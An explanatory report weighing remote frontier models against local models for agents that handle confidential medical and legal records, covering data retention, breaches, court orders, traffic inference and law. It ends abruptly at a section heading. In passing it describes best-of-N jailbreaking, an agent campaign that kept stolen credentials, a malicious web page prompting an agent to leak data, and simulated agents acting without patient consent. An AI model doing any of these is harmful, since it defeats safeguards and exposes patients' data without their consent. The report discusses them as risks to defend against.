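# Sensitive data and the choice between remote frontier models and local ones

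## What is being chosen when an agent runs locally or remotely

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and reading their results. An institution that wants an agent to handle confidential material, such as medical records or legal files, has to decide where the model runs. The most capable models at a given time, known as frontier models, usually run only on servers belonging to their makers or the makers' cloud partners, so using one means sending the confidential text to another company. The institution can instead run a model on its own machines, which keeps the text in-house, but the models it can run there are generally weaker and make more mistakes.

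A hospital might use an agent to draft an appeal after an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's newer rheumatoid arthritis drug because the file does not show that two cheaper ones failed first. Insurers do apply rules like this, and *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) uses 45 test cases based on such rules to assess how well models argue for an insurer's approval. The appeal also takes the agent through several computer systems. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 100 hours of observing hospital staff do administrative work, in which they routinely carried information from one system to another.

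The agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program, often called a harness. The harness runs on the hospital's computers, sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

In the first call, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the task, and the model outputs a request to open the denial notice. The harness opens the notice and adds it to the text, including the patient's name, date of birth, member number and diagnosis. The second call contains all of this, and the model outputs a request for the insurer's policy on the drug. The third call adds the policy, and the model outputs a request for the patient's clinic notes. The notes run to a dozen pages and record the two failed drugs, which the appeal needs, along with a past spell of depression and a remark about drinking that are irrelevant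 to it. The fourth call and every later one include the notes, while the agent looks up blood results, drafts the letter, corrects a date and attaches documents. Nobody at the hospital reads these calls before they go out. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 traffic, defines agentic work as work in which one request can set off a long run of model and tool calls with no human input in between.

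The repetition follows from how the services work. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with each request. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the same pattern in the company's coding agent, Codex. The harness appends each tool result to the earlier prompt and sends all of it again, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

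### How the context grows

The text that goes to the model at one step is the context. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the instructions take *b* tokens, each step adds *a* tokens, and a record of *r* tokens arrives after call *k*. Over *n* calls the harness sends

*nb* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *r*(*n* − *k*)

tokens in all. For the appeal, take 40 calls, instructions of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens a step, and clinic notes of 10,000 tokens that arrive after the third call. The three terms come to 200,000, 780,000 and 370,000, or 1.35 million tokens. The different text among them amounts to only 54,000 tokens. The hospital sends its material 25 times over on average, and the clinic notes travel in 37 of the 40 calls.

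Forty calls is a modest assumption. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests for insurance approval, appeals and related work in simulated hospital and insurer software. People needed 21 steps on average, while the agents averaged between 41 and 142 depending on the model. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) recorded averages of 46 to 127 steps per case in simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates.

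A single chat question discloses much less than an agent session. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports that sessions in a consumer chat service averaged 1.9 turns with about 2,300 tokens of input each. Coding agent sessions averaged 83.4 model calls with about 154,000 tokens each, which makes the total input per session nearly 3,000 times as large. The coding logs come from *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of real sessions with Claude Code and Codex. *TokTier* (2026) finds that the median Claude Code step in these logs re-read 126,180 tokens of earlier text and added 857 new ones. Coding is probably the extreme case. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* also includes simulated customer-service agents, which averaged 11 to 16 turns with 11,000 to 15,000 tokens each. An insurance appeal plausibly falls between customer service and coding.

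A company that receives the notes 37 times does not learn 37 times as much from them. But every call after the third includes the psychiatric history, even a request to reformat a date. Switching to another provider's model partway through also sends that provider everything gathered so far, unless the harness trims the context first.

Harnesses can shorten the history sent to the model. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary when the context nears the model's limit. A main agent can also hand a subtask to a subagent, which starts with an empty history and returns only its final answer. In the appeal, a subagent could read all the clinic notes and return two drug names with their dates, although the notes would still reach whichever model the subagent runs on. Bedi and colleagues' test harness carries forward a short summary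 of each screen instead of the full history. Its instructions require the summary to include IDs, names and dates, so identifying details are the most likely to remain.

A provider can also store the conversation itself, so that later requests carry only what is new. Anthropic offers this in a trial version and deletes the stored thread within an hour of its last use. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default unless the developer turns storage off. Storing the conversation shortens the requests but leaves a copy with the provider. Bolin says Codex resends everything partly to support customers who want nothing kept.

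### Remote, local and private cloud

A remote model runs on machines that another organisation controls, while a local model runs on machines that the institution owns or solely controls. Private cloud deployment is an intermediate option in which the institution rents machines reserved for its use and loads a model onto them. The institution chooses the software and keeps the logs, but another company owns the hardware. Local and private cloud deployments normally use open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

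An agent can run on the user's computer and still use a remote model. Bolin calls the command-line version of Codex a "local software agent", and it reads files and runs commands on the user's own computer, but it sends its prompts over the internet to OpenAI's servers. If the user points the same program at a compatible server inside the institution, the model is local, although the screen may look much the same.

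Public weights don't make a model local either. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does almost the same job as the hospital's and was designed to comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model hosted on the servers of a company called Groq. In tests on synthetic claims, the agent's compliance step removed all 280 identifiers it was meant to catch from the finished reports. That keeps those identifiers from whoever receives a report, but the text the coordinating model took in earlier had already gone to Groq. With real patients, this would be a remote deployment like any other, and a hospital that wanted to use the same model locally would have to download the weights and run them itself.

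The distinction also matters for reading test results. Chen and colleagues reached their open-weight models through OpenRouter, which gives access to models hosted elsewhere. Their scores show how good those models are, but a hospital would get similar results on its own machines only if it could run the same models at full size. The setup in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) is closer to the real choice, with a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, running on the researchers' own server and Claude and GPT models running on Amazon's cloud. Those cloud models are remote too, even though Amazon did not make them.

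### Who bears the two losses

Sending the record to a remote model risks exposure, meaning that someone who should not have the sensitive data could read it. Using a local model instead risks extra errors, meaning failures beyond those the remote model would have made on the same work.

The extra failures from choosing a local model are its failures minus those the remote model would have had. Bedi and colleagues gave agents 60 tasks in handling denied claims, the harder ones ending in a filed appeal. Their best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own computer-control software, completed 15 tasks (25%), while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, completed 8 (13.3%). A hospital choosing Kimi would therefore have had 7 more failures than the 45 it would have had with Claude. When Claude ran with the same software as Kimi, it completed 10 tasks (16.7%), which reduced the difference to 2. These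 models are from early 2026, and newer ones may differ by more or less, but the example shows how much of an apparent gap between models can come from the software around them.

Exposing medical records mainly harms the patient, who did not choose the model and cannot change a medical history like a stolen password. The hospital faces legal penalties and a loss of trust, but their severity depends on whether anyone finds out. A law firm's clients are in the same position.

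The harm from an extra error depends on when the insurer refused coverage. A failed appeal after treatment usually leaves the hospital unpaid or the patient with a bill, while a failed appeal before treatment means a delay or no treatment. In a 2023 survey of American doctors that Awan and Raza cite, 94% reported that insurers' approval requirements delayed care, and 80% said the requirements had led patients to abandon a recommended treatment. Vasudevan and colleagues point out that an agent cannot take back a submitted appeal. Staff can spend time checking drafts before they are sent, but any error they miss reaches the insurer. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which collects material for training systems of this kind, warns that careless use of poor letter-writing software does most harm to the most vulnerable patients.

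The two losses also overlap, because an agent can expose data by mistake wherever its model runs. In simulations by Vasudevan and colleagues, 921 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of them broke a procedural rule. In 164 of those, the agent acted without a permission it needed, and most permission failures concerned the patient's consent. A weaker local model that sends records to the wrong clinic has leaked them, as a careless provider would. Whether running the agent locally lowers the total risk of exposure therefore depends partly on what the agent may send out by itself. A hospital can reduce that risk by having a person approve each outgoing document.

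### Leaving the work to people, and the options in between

The hospital can also leave the appeal to its staff. No record then goes to a model provider, and the errors are the familiar human ones, but the work takes time. Awan and Raza estimate that a letter asking for an insurer's approval takes a doctor about 25 minutes, and that such requests cost an independent practice $68,274 per doctor each year. Vasudevan and colleagues cite about 13 hours of doctors' and staff time a week. These figures are for requests made before treatment, which are more routine than appeals, so an appeal may well take longer.

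When appeals are left to people, some are never written, and that loss is easy to overlook. Patients in households earning under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial, according to research that Vasudevan and colleagues cite. Even a mediocre local agent may help a patient whose denial would otherwise go unchallenged, provided someone checks what it sends, but it may make things worse for a patient whose case an experienced member of staff would have handled.

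Few institutions choose simply between a frontier model and a local one. Some have no local option. Awan and Raza, for example, left open-weight models out of their comparison because most independent practices lack the equipment to host them. Providers also sell protections along with their models. Anthropic lists standard calls to its models, except for a group it calls Covered Models, as eligible for zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. The gap in ability between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about four months in May 2026, though many of those open-weight models are too large for a hospital's own machines. The hospital can also strip names out of the notes before sending them, or split the job so that a local model reads the record and a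 remote one sees only what the letter needs.

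## What a remote call reveals and who could see it

An institution can find out what its agent discloses by recording the requests its harness sends during one real session and reading them. Staff then list each kind of material sent, who could read it and by what route, how likely that is, and how much harm it would do. For the hospital's appeal, the list could begin like this.

| What leaves | In the appeal | Why it matters |
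|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The hospital's instructions, the draft letters | They show how the hospital argues its cases |
| Files | The denial notice, the clinic notes | Diagnosis, member number, psychiatric history |
| Tool results | Blood results, screens from the insurer's website | A screen can show other patients |
| Credentials | A password or access key, if one enters the text | It opens records the agent never read |
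| Metadata | Account, time, network address, amount of text | It shows who uses the service, when and how much |

The data on screens the agent opens is easy to overlook. If the agent opens a list of pending denials to find the right case, the whole list enters the context, including the names of patients unrelated to the appeal. Credentials need a separate check because a harness can log in to the insurer's website and keep the password out of the model's text, but an agent that uses web pages as a person would may need the password to type it.

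Even under a contract that forbids storing the text, the provider keeps some metadata because it needs it for billing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata from corporate customers and that details of what it contains are hard to find. OpenAI says the metadata helps it understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects. Neither company trains models on it.

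### Staff and subcontractors

Encryption protects the notes on their way to the provider, but a model ordinarily works on readable text, so the provider's machines hold the notes in that form during processing. Whether a person reads them depends on the provider's rules. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for instance after an automated safety system flags it. Clinic notes that mention an overdose or violence at home resemble what such systems look for, so hospital text may draw more review than most business text. A hospital can ask how often its account triggers a flag.

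If the hospital buys the model through a cloud company, the reviewers may work for that company. AWS's *Data retention*, part of the documentation for Amazon's model service Bedrock, describes a mode in which Amazon staff review inputs and outputs but the model's maker sees neither. Some makers require this review for their models on Bedrock, so customers must accept it to use those models.

Providers also pass data to other companies. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, last updated on 9 July 2026, names 19 outside companies. Seventeen serve at least part of the API, the interface through which a harness sends its requests. Six supply cloud computing, and the customer-support firms receive only what a customer shares in a support case. The moderators matter more for clinic notes, because OpenAI may send them samples of text that its models flag as breaking its policies. These firms include TaskUs,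 which works from the Philippines, and Accenture, which works from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Data held by an analytics or support company can also be stolen. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. The data included API customers' names and email addresses but no prompts or answers.

### Breaches and other customers

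A breach at the provider can expose the text that users send. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. Software bugs can also expose data, on a smaller scale. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

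The damage from a breach grows with the amount of text in storage. A hospital that sends 20 appeals a day to a provider that keeps text for 30 days has about 600 patients' notes stored there at any moment. If the provider keeps nothing, an attacker who copies its storage gets no notes, but one who can watch the live system could still read them as they are processed.

Other customers of the same provider can sometimes learn what a prompt contained. Many providers cache recently processed text so that requests with the same opening run faster. If several customers share that cache, one of them can infer from a fast reply that another recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues audited commercial services in early 2025 and detected sharing between organisations at seven providers, including OpenAI. Providers may have separated their caches since. The technique confirms a guess about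 what someone sent, so the risk is far greater for short, predictable prompts than for a dozen pages of clinic notes.

### Courts and governments

A court can make a provider keep text it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing either. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

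According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with such an agreement, for whom OpenAI had no stored data to preserve. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

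OpenAI's duty to keep new data lasted 136 days. It ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had agreed to. OpenAI must still hold the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the output logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites. In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data and that it would not give the data to the Times at that time.

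Courts can order a provider to produce logs as well as preserve them. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from the period before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Lawyers looking for copied news stories have little interest in a patient's medical details, so the chance that this case harmed any one patient is small. But in the summer of 2025, API customers on ordinary terms lost their 30-day deletion because of a lawsuit they were not part of. OpenAI's terms allow this because they promise deletion unless the law requires the company to keep the data. Courts can also order a hospital to produce its own records, but then the hospital receives the order itself and its lawyers can object before any data leaves.

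Storing data abroad does not remove the risk of a US order to disclose it. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, a communications or cloud provider within US jurisdiction must comply with valid orders for data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them. OpenAI offers eligible customers storage in ten places, including Europe and Japan, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. This helps with local storage rules but leaves the data under an American company's control. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a foreign court order alone is not a sufficient ground for sending personal data out of the EU without an international agreement behind it. A provider that receives an American warrant for a European patient's notes may therefore face conflicting duties, and so could an institution that rents machines from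 an American cloud company for a private cloud deployment.

### Training and know-how

Customers often fear that a provider will train its next model on their text and that the model will later repeat it to someone else. Models can repeat training text, which is why OpenAI needed the filter in the copyright case. They are more likely to repeat a widely copied news article than one patient's notes that appear once among trillions of words, though repeating the notes is still possible.

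OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI repeated this commitment in January 2026 for its business products and API, and Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* states it for commercial products. However, Anthropic may train on material that a user reports through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, a customer who switches on Development Partner Mode also lets the company train on what it submits. A hospital therefore needs to control who can change its account settings and make sure staff know that rating an answer can send the whole exchange to the provider.

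Companies also worry more broadly that suppliers will learn how they work. In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this the "Reverse Information Paradox". Raj (2026), in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*, traces the name to the economist Kenneth Arrow. In Arrow's paradox the seller of information bears the risk, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay. In Nadella's version the buyer bears the risk, because a company has to reveal its own knowledge to make a model useful, and so gives up knowledge as well as money. Nadella is most concerned about the corrections that staff make to a model's mistakes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*. In the appeal, these would be the edits an experienced nurse makes to turn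 a weak letter into one that insurers accept.

Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, had made a harsher accusation on CNBC on 1 July. He said that businesses were "livid" and that AI companies were "stealing" their "weights and alpha" (alpha is the know-how that gives a firm its edge). The interview was supposed to be about a product that Palantir had launched with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data*.

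Both executives' companies sell what the executives recommend. Nadella advises companies to keep their data in their own cloud environments and use software that lets them switch between models. Nolan notes that Microsoft sells both. Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the warning more surprising. According to Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026), Palantir works with the two labs but also competes with them to be the platform on which companies use AI.

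In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat*, Fortune editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) found no evidence that the labs take customers' intellectual property in the way Karp described, and pointed to their policies against training on business data without consent. "Design partners" have more reason to worry, because they test unreleased models and show the labs much more of their work. The design software company Figma withdrew from a joint launch with Anthropic after finding that Anthropic's product competed with its own more directly than it had understood. Kahn is cautious about similar stories from other companies, because many come from investors in Palantir.

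A supplier that promises not to train on a customer's text can still study how customers use its service. According to Kahn, OpenAI and Anthropic do economic research on anonymised data from consumer services and direct API traffic, but not on traffic that arrives through the big cloud companies. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that many security experts suspect subtler ways of learning from customers, which is hard to test from outside. A software firm whose product the AI company might build has more to lose from this than a hospital, whose skill at writing appeals is of little use to an AI company.

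### Inference from encrypted traffic

Someone who watches an encrypted connection cannot read the words but can see how much data passes and when. Most chat services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the sizes and timing of the pieces vary with the content. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about research on this problem, includes among the possible watchers a government with access to an internet provider, someone on the local network, and someone on the same Wi-Fi.

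In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models from major providers by trying to pick out conversations on a chosen topic, such as money laundering, from among 10,000 times as many others. For many models, every conversation they flagged was on the topic, but they found only 5 to 20% of the conversations they were looking for. Among a million ordinary conversations and 100 on the topic, that would mean 5 to 20 correct flags and no false ones. An attack this precise is dangerous where a government punishes interest in a subject, even if it misses most people. Each of the three defences they tested weakened the attack, but none stopped it. Providers have since added some protection.

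Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested how much someone watching the traffic could learn about which model was used and for what kind of work. They sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, for 60,000 exchanges, and trained a classifier on the size, direction and timing of the data packets. It identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The abstract reports 76.7% accuracy in distinguishing six kinds of prompt. A stricter test, which used only the reply traffic and prompts that were not in the classifier's training data, gave 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

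The same researchers recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of work, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. Their classifier identified the kind of work with up to 90.7% accuracy, and with about 85% in the detailed tests. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78.0%, depending on how the team coordinated. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised one way and tested on teams organised another way.

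These figures probably overstate the danger to a real hospital. Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open-weight models on their own server and did not measure any commercial service, and their classifier only had to choose from a fixed list. If 1 in 100 sessions on a busy network involved clinical reasoning, and a classifier were right 86% of the time with its errors spread evenly over the other nine kinds of work, it would flag about 9 of the 10 clinical sessions in every 1,000, along with about 15 others. Nearly two in three flags would be wrong.

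Someone watching a hospital's connection already knows that the hospital does medical work. A law firm is at greater risk, since a sudden burst of contract analysis could hint at a client's deal before the client announces it.

### How likely each route is

There appears to be no public count of AI data leaks by route, and the available numbers measure different things. The 88 million logs in the copyright case are data that a court ordered OpenAI to produce. The seven providers in the caching audit had a weakness that attackers may never have used. The traffic percentages come from experiments. Known breaches are single incidents, and companies may not discover or disclose others. The ratings below are therefore judgements, and they apply to one appeal that a hospital sends over an ordinary API with 30-day storage.

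| Route | Likelihood | Harm to the patient | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider staff or moderators | Low | Moderate: a stranger reads part of the notes | Notes that trigger safety filters |
| Breach of the provider or a subcontractor | Low, but it can hit every stored case at once | Severe if the notes become public | How long the provider keeps text |
| Court order or warrant | Low for storage beyond the promised date, very low for anyone reading this case | Small, unless the patient is the person under investigation | The patient's legal situation |
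| Training | Very low | Moderate if the text resurfaces | A changed setting or a feedback button |
| Traffic inference | Very low | Slight for a hospital | Work whose existence is secret |

For this hospital, a breach deserves most of the attention, and storing less text is the most effective single step to limit it. A lawyer defending a journalist whom a government wants to prosecute would worry most about a court order.

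### What local running leaves open

Running the model locally keeps the notes from the provider and its subcontractors, but somebody still has to secure the computers that process them. A harness that logs its calls may keep 37 copies of the clinic notes in a folder outside the medical record system, where a curious employee could read them and the hospital's usual checks on who opens a record may not apply. A basic security mistake left the DeepSeek database open to the internet, and a hospital's technicians can make the same mistake.

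*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that look up documents and pass them to a model. Centralised systems may expose questions and retrieved passages to the provider. Local systems are vulnerable to tampering with the document index and have less capacity for monitoring. The survey's local systems include phones and small devices, so a hospital with a staffed server room should do better on monitoring than a clinic with one machine. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies moving to their own models are "trading control for responsibility".

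A local agent with web access can also send data out by itself. It might put the patient's name into a search query, or a malicious web page might cause it to send more. A hospital can limit this by letting the agent's machine connect only to the few addresses it needs, such as the insurer's website.

### What the law forbids and what it allows on conditions

Most of the relevant rules allow institutions to send confidential records to an outside company under certain conditions, although many institutions assume the law forbids it.

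HIPAA regulations allow an American hospital to give patient records to a company that works on its behalf, called a business associate, after the two sign a contract. The contract must limit what the company may do with the records, require safeguards and breach reports, and bind subcontractors to the same restrictions. A hospital that sent clinic notes without such a contract would break the rules even if nobody read the notes. OpenAI offers these contracts to healthcare customers of its API.

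HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule also applies to payment matters, which include insurance appeals. It requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only what the purpose requires. Sending the patient's psychiatric history with every call is hard to defend under this rule. The rule also covers internal use, so a local agent that reads the whole file raises the same question.

The GDPR prohibits processing health data, with exceptions that include one for medical care. Where an exception applies, Article 28 lets a hospital use an outside processor under a contract that requires the processor to follow the hospital's instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor also needs the hospital's authorisation before it uses subcontractors. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* makes the company a processor in this sense.

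Further conditions apply when data leave the European Economic Area. Unless the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately, the parties need another safeguard, most often contract clauses that the Commission has approved. Letting someone outside the area read the text is also a transfer, even if the text is stored in Europe. If a moderator in the Philippines reviewed a flagged letter about a German patient, that reading would need its own legal basis.

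Rules on professional secrecy vary more by country. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure. In 2024 the association advised that lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information about the client into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. A provider's terms on training therefore affect whether a lawyer needs consent. German criminal law lets doctors and lawyers share secrets with outside helpers as far as the work requires, but they must bind those helpers to secrecy. A client's contract with the firm can also forbid any outside processing, even where the law allows it.

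The rules on classified information come closest to banning remote calls. Under the American executive order, a person can see such information only with official clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know, and the staff behind an ordinary commercial API do not meet those conditions. An agency that wants to use an agent for classified work has to run the model on its own approved machines or in a cloud that the government has authorised for that level of secrecy.

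## What providers promise about data and what they can enforce

Outside classified work, the law mostly lets an institution send confidential records to a provider that signs the right contract. The hospital then has to judge what the provider has promised and what, besides the contract, would stop the provider's staff or an intruder from reading the notes. The table lists the main protections, several of which can be combined, starting with the one that relies most on the provider's word.

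| Protection | What happens to the notes | What the hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The provider stores them but does not train models on them | Its security, its staff and its word |
| Limited retention | The provider deletes them after a fixed time, often 30 days | Its security until then, and that it deletes every copy |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | The provider discards them after answering | That it does discard them, apart from listed exceptions |
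| Storage under customer-held keys | Nobody can read the stored text without a key that the hospital controls | The provider's software, which still reads the text to work on it |
| Confidential computing | The provider's machines process them in memory that the operator cannot read | The chip maker, and the software that the chip reports |

### Promises not to train and to delete

OpenAI has kept API data out of training by default since 1 March 2023. A hospital cannot confirm this from outside. It could plant an invented sentence in its prompts and test whether a later model completes it, but models rarely memorise text that appears only once in their training data, so it would prove little if the model failed to complete the sentence.

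Deletion after 30 days is just as hard to confirm, and it has exceptions. OpenAI can keep its abuse-monitoring logs for longer if the law requires it or if the company considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic can keep text that its safety systems have flagged for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

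If safety systems flag 1 in 100 of the hospital's 20 daily appeals and the provider keeps the flagged ones for two years, 146 accumulate on top of the 600 in ordinary storage. A reviewer is most likely to open the flagged appeals.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

A hospital must apply to OpenAI for approval to use ZDR, accept extra requirements and take responsibility for how its users behave. Administrators can then set ZDR for the whole organisation or project by project, and can switch it off for a single project. A developer who sets up the appeals agent in a project without ZDR could therefore send clinic notes under the ordinary 30-day rule without noticing. OpenAI also offers a weaker setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps text out of the abuse logs but still lets features that need storage store it.

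Calls that send the whole conversation each time are eligible for ZDR, which is why Codex can serve ZDR customers, but most features that store data for the customer are not. If the harness uploads the clinic notes to OpenAI as a file instead of including them in the prompt, OpenAI keeps the file until someone deletes it. Anthropic does the same with uploaded files, and it keeps some cached data for up to 24 hours when a developer asks for answers in a fixed format. Even on eligible calls, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from processing the prompt for up to 24 hours, so that the next call with the same opening runs faster.

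Data sent to tools can also fall outside the provider's promises. When the agent calls a tool that another company hosts, that company's retention rules apply. OpenAI's contract for American health data does not cover its live web search either. If an agent used that search to look up the insurer's drug policy and included the patient's diagnosis in the query, it would be disclosing health data without the contract that HIPAA requires. The contract can cover a version that searches only stored copies of web pages if the project has ZDR.

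Location is a separate setting. OpenAI will store customer text in ten regions, but only the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates also offer processing within the region. A Japanese hospital can therefore store its text in Japan while OpenAI processes it elsewhere.

Whatever agreement the customer has signed, OpenAI scans incoming images and files for child sexual abuse material. Even under ZDR, it keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. American law requires the company to report such material. Few insurance appeals include photographs, but a children's clinic that attached pictures of a skin disease could trigger a false match, and a reviewer outside the clinic would then see the patient's image.

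### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform that offers them, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The change mainly affected customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored other customers' text. They could keep ZDR for older models, but they had to turn on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use the new ones.

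Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the filters. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A filter that checks each request alone and keeps no record cannot detect the long run of near-identical failures that is the clearest sign of an attack.

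According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, in which someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Theft of a customer's access key, which a hospital has a direct interest in catching, is also hard to spot from single requests because the thief's requests can look like the customer's own.

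Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described one such attack, on about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). This supports storing text for a while, but it doesn't settle who should hold it or for how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued only that the period must be meaningful, and has not made a case for 30 days in particular. The argument for storing text would be much stronger with a count of the attacks that single-request filters missed and stored text revealed.

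Customers mostly accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their reasons. Adding a company that holds sensitive data means notifying their own customers, changing contracts and satisfying internal rules on storage and audits. They also objected to who would review the data, because rules limit who may see privileged legal papers and drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance. Many businesses stayed away from Fable 5. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors did not adopt the same policy.

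OpenAI answered on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which reaffirmed ZDR for the company's most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the first to test the system.

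On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts. More than 100 customers helped design it, including all the American banks that regulators class as globally important. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR, and Anthropic later extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer to a customer's internal applications and lets the company change or withdraw it. A hospital that buys its appeals agent from a software firm would depend on the terms between that firm and Anthropic.

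By early December 2026 both systems were in use, though neither was open to every customer. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by the AI consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation now lists the system as an option for approved customers. Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that Anthropic's system had entered public beta. Customers can use it through Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft's to follow. Anthropic's ZDR terms normally exclude beta products, so a hospital that joins now should have the protection written into its agreement.

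### How customer-held keys work

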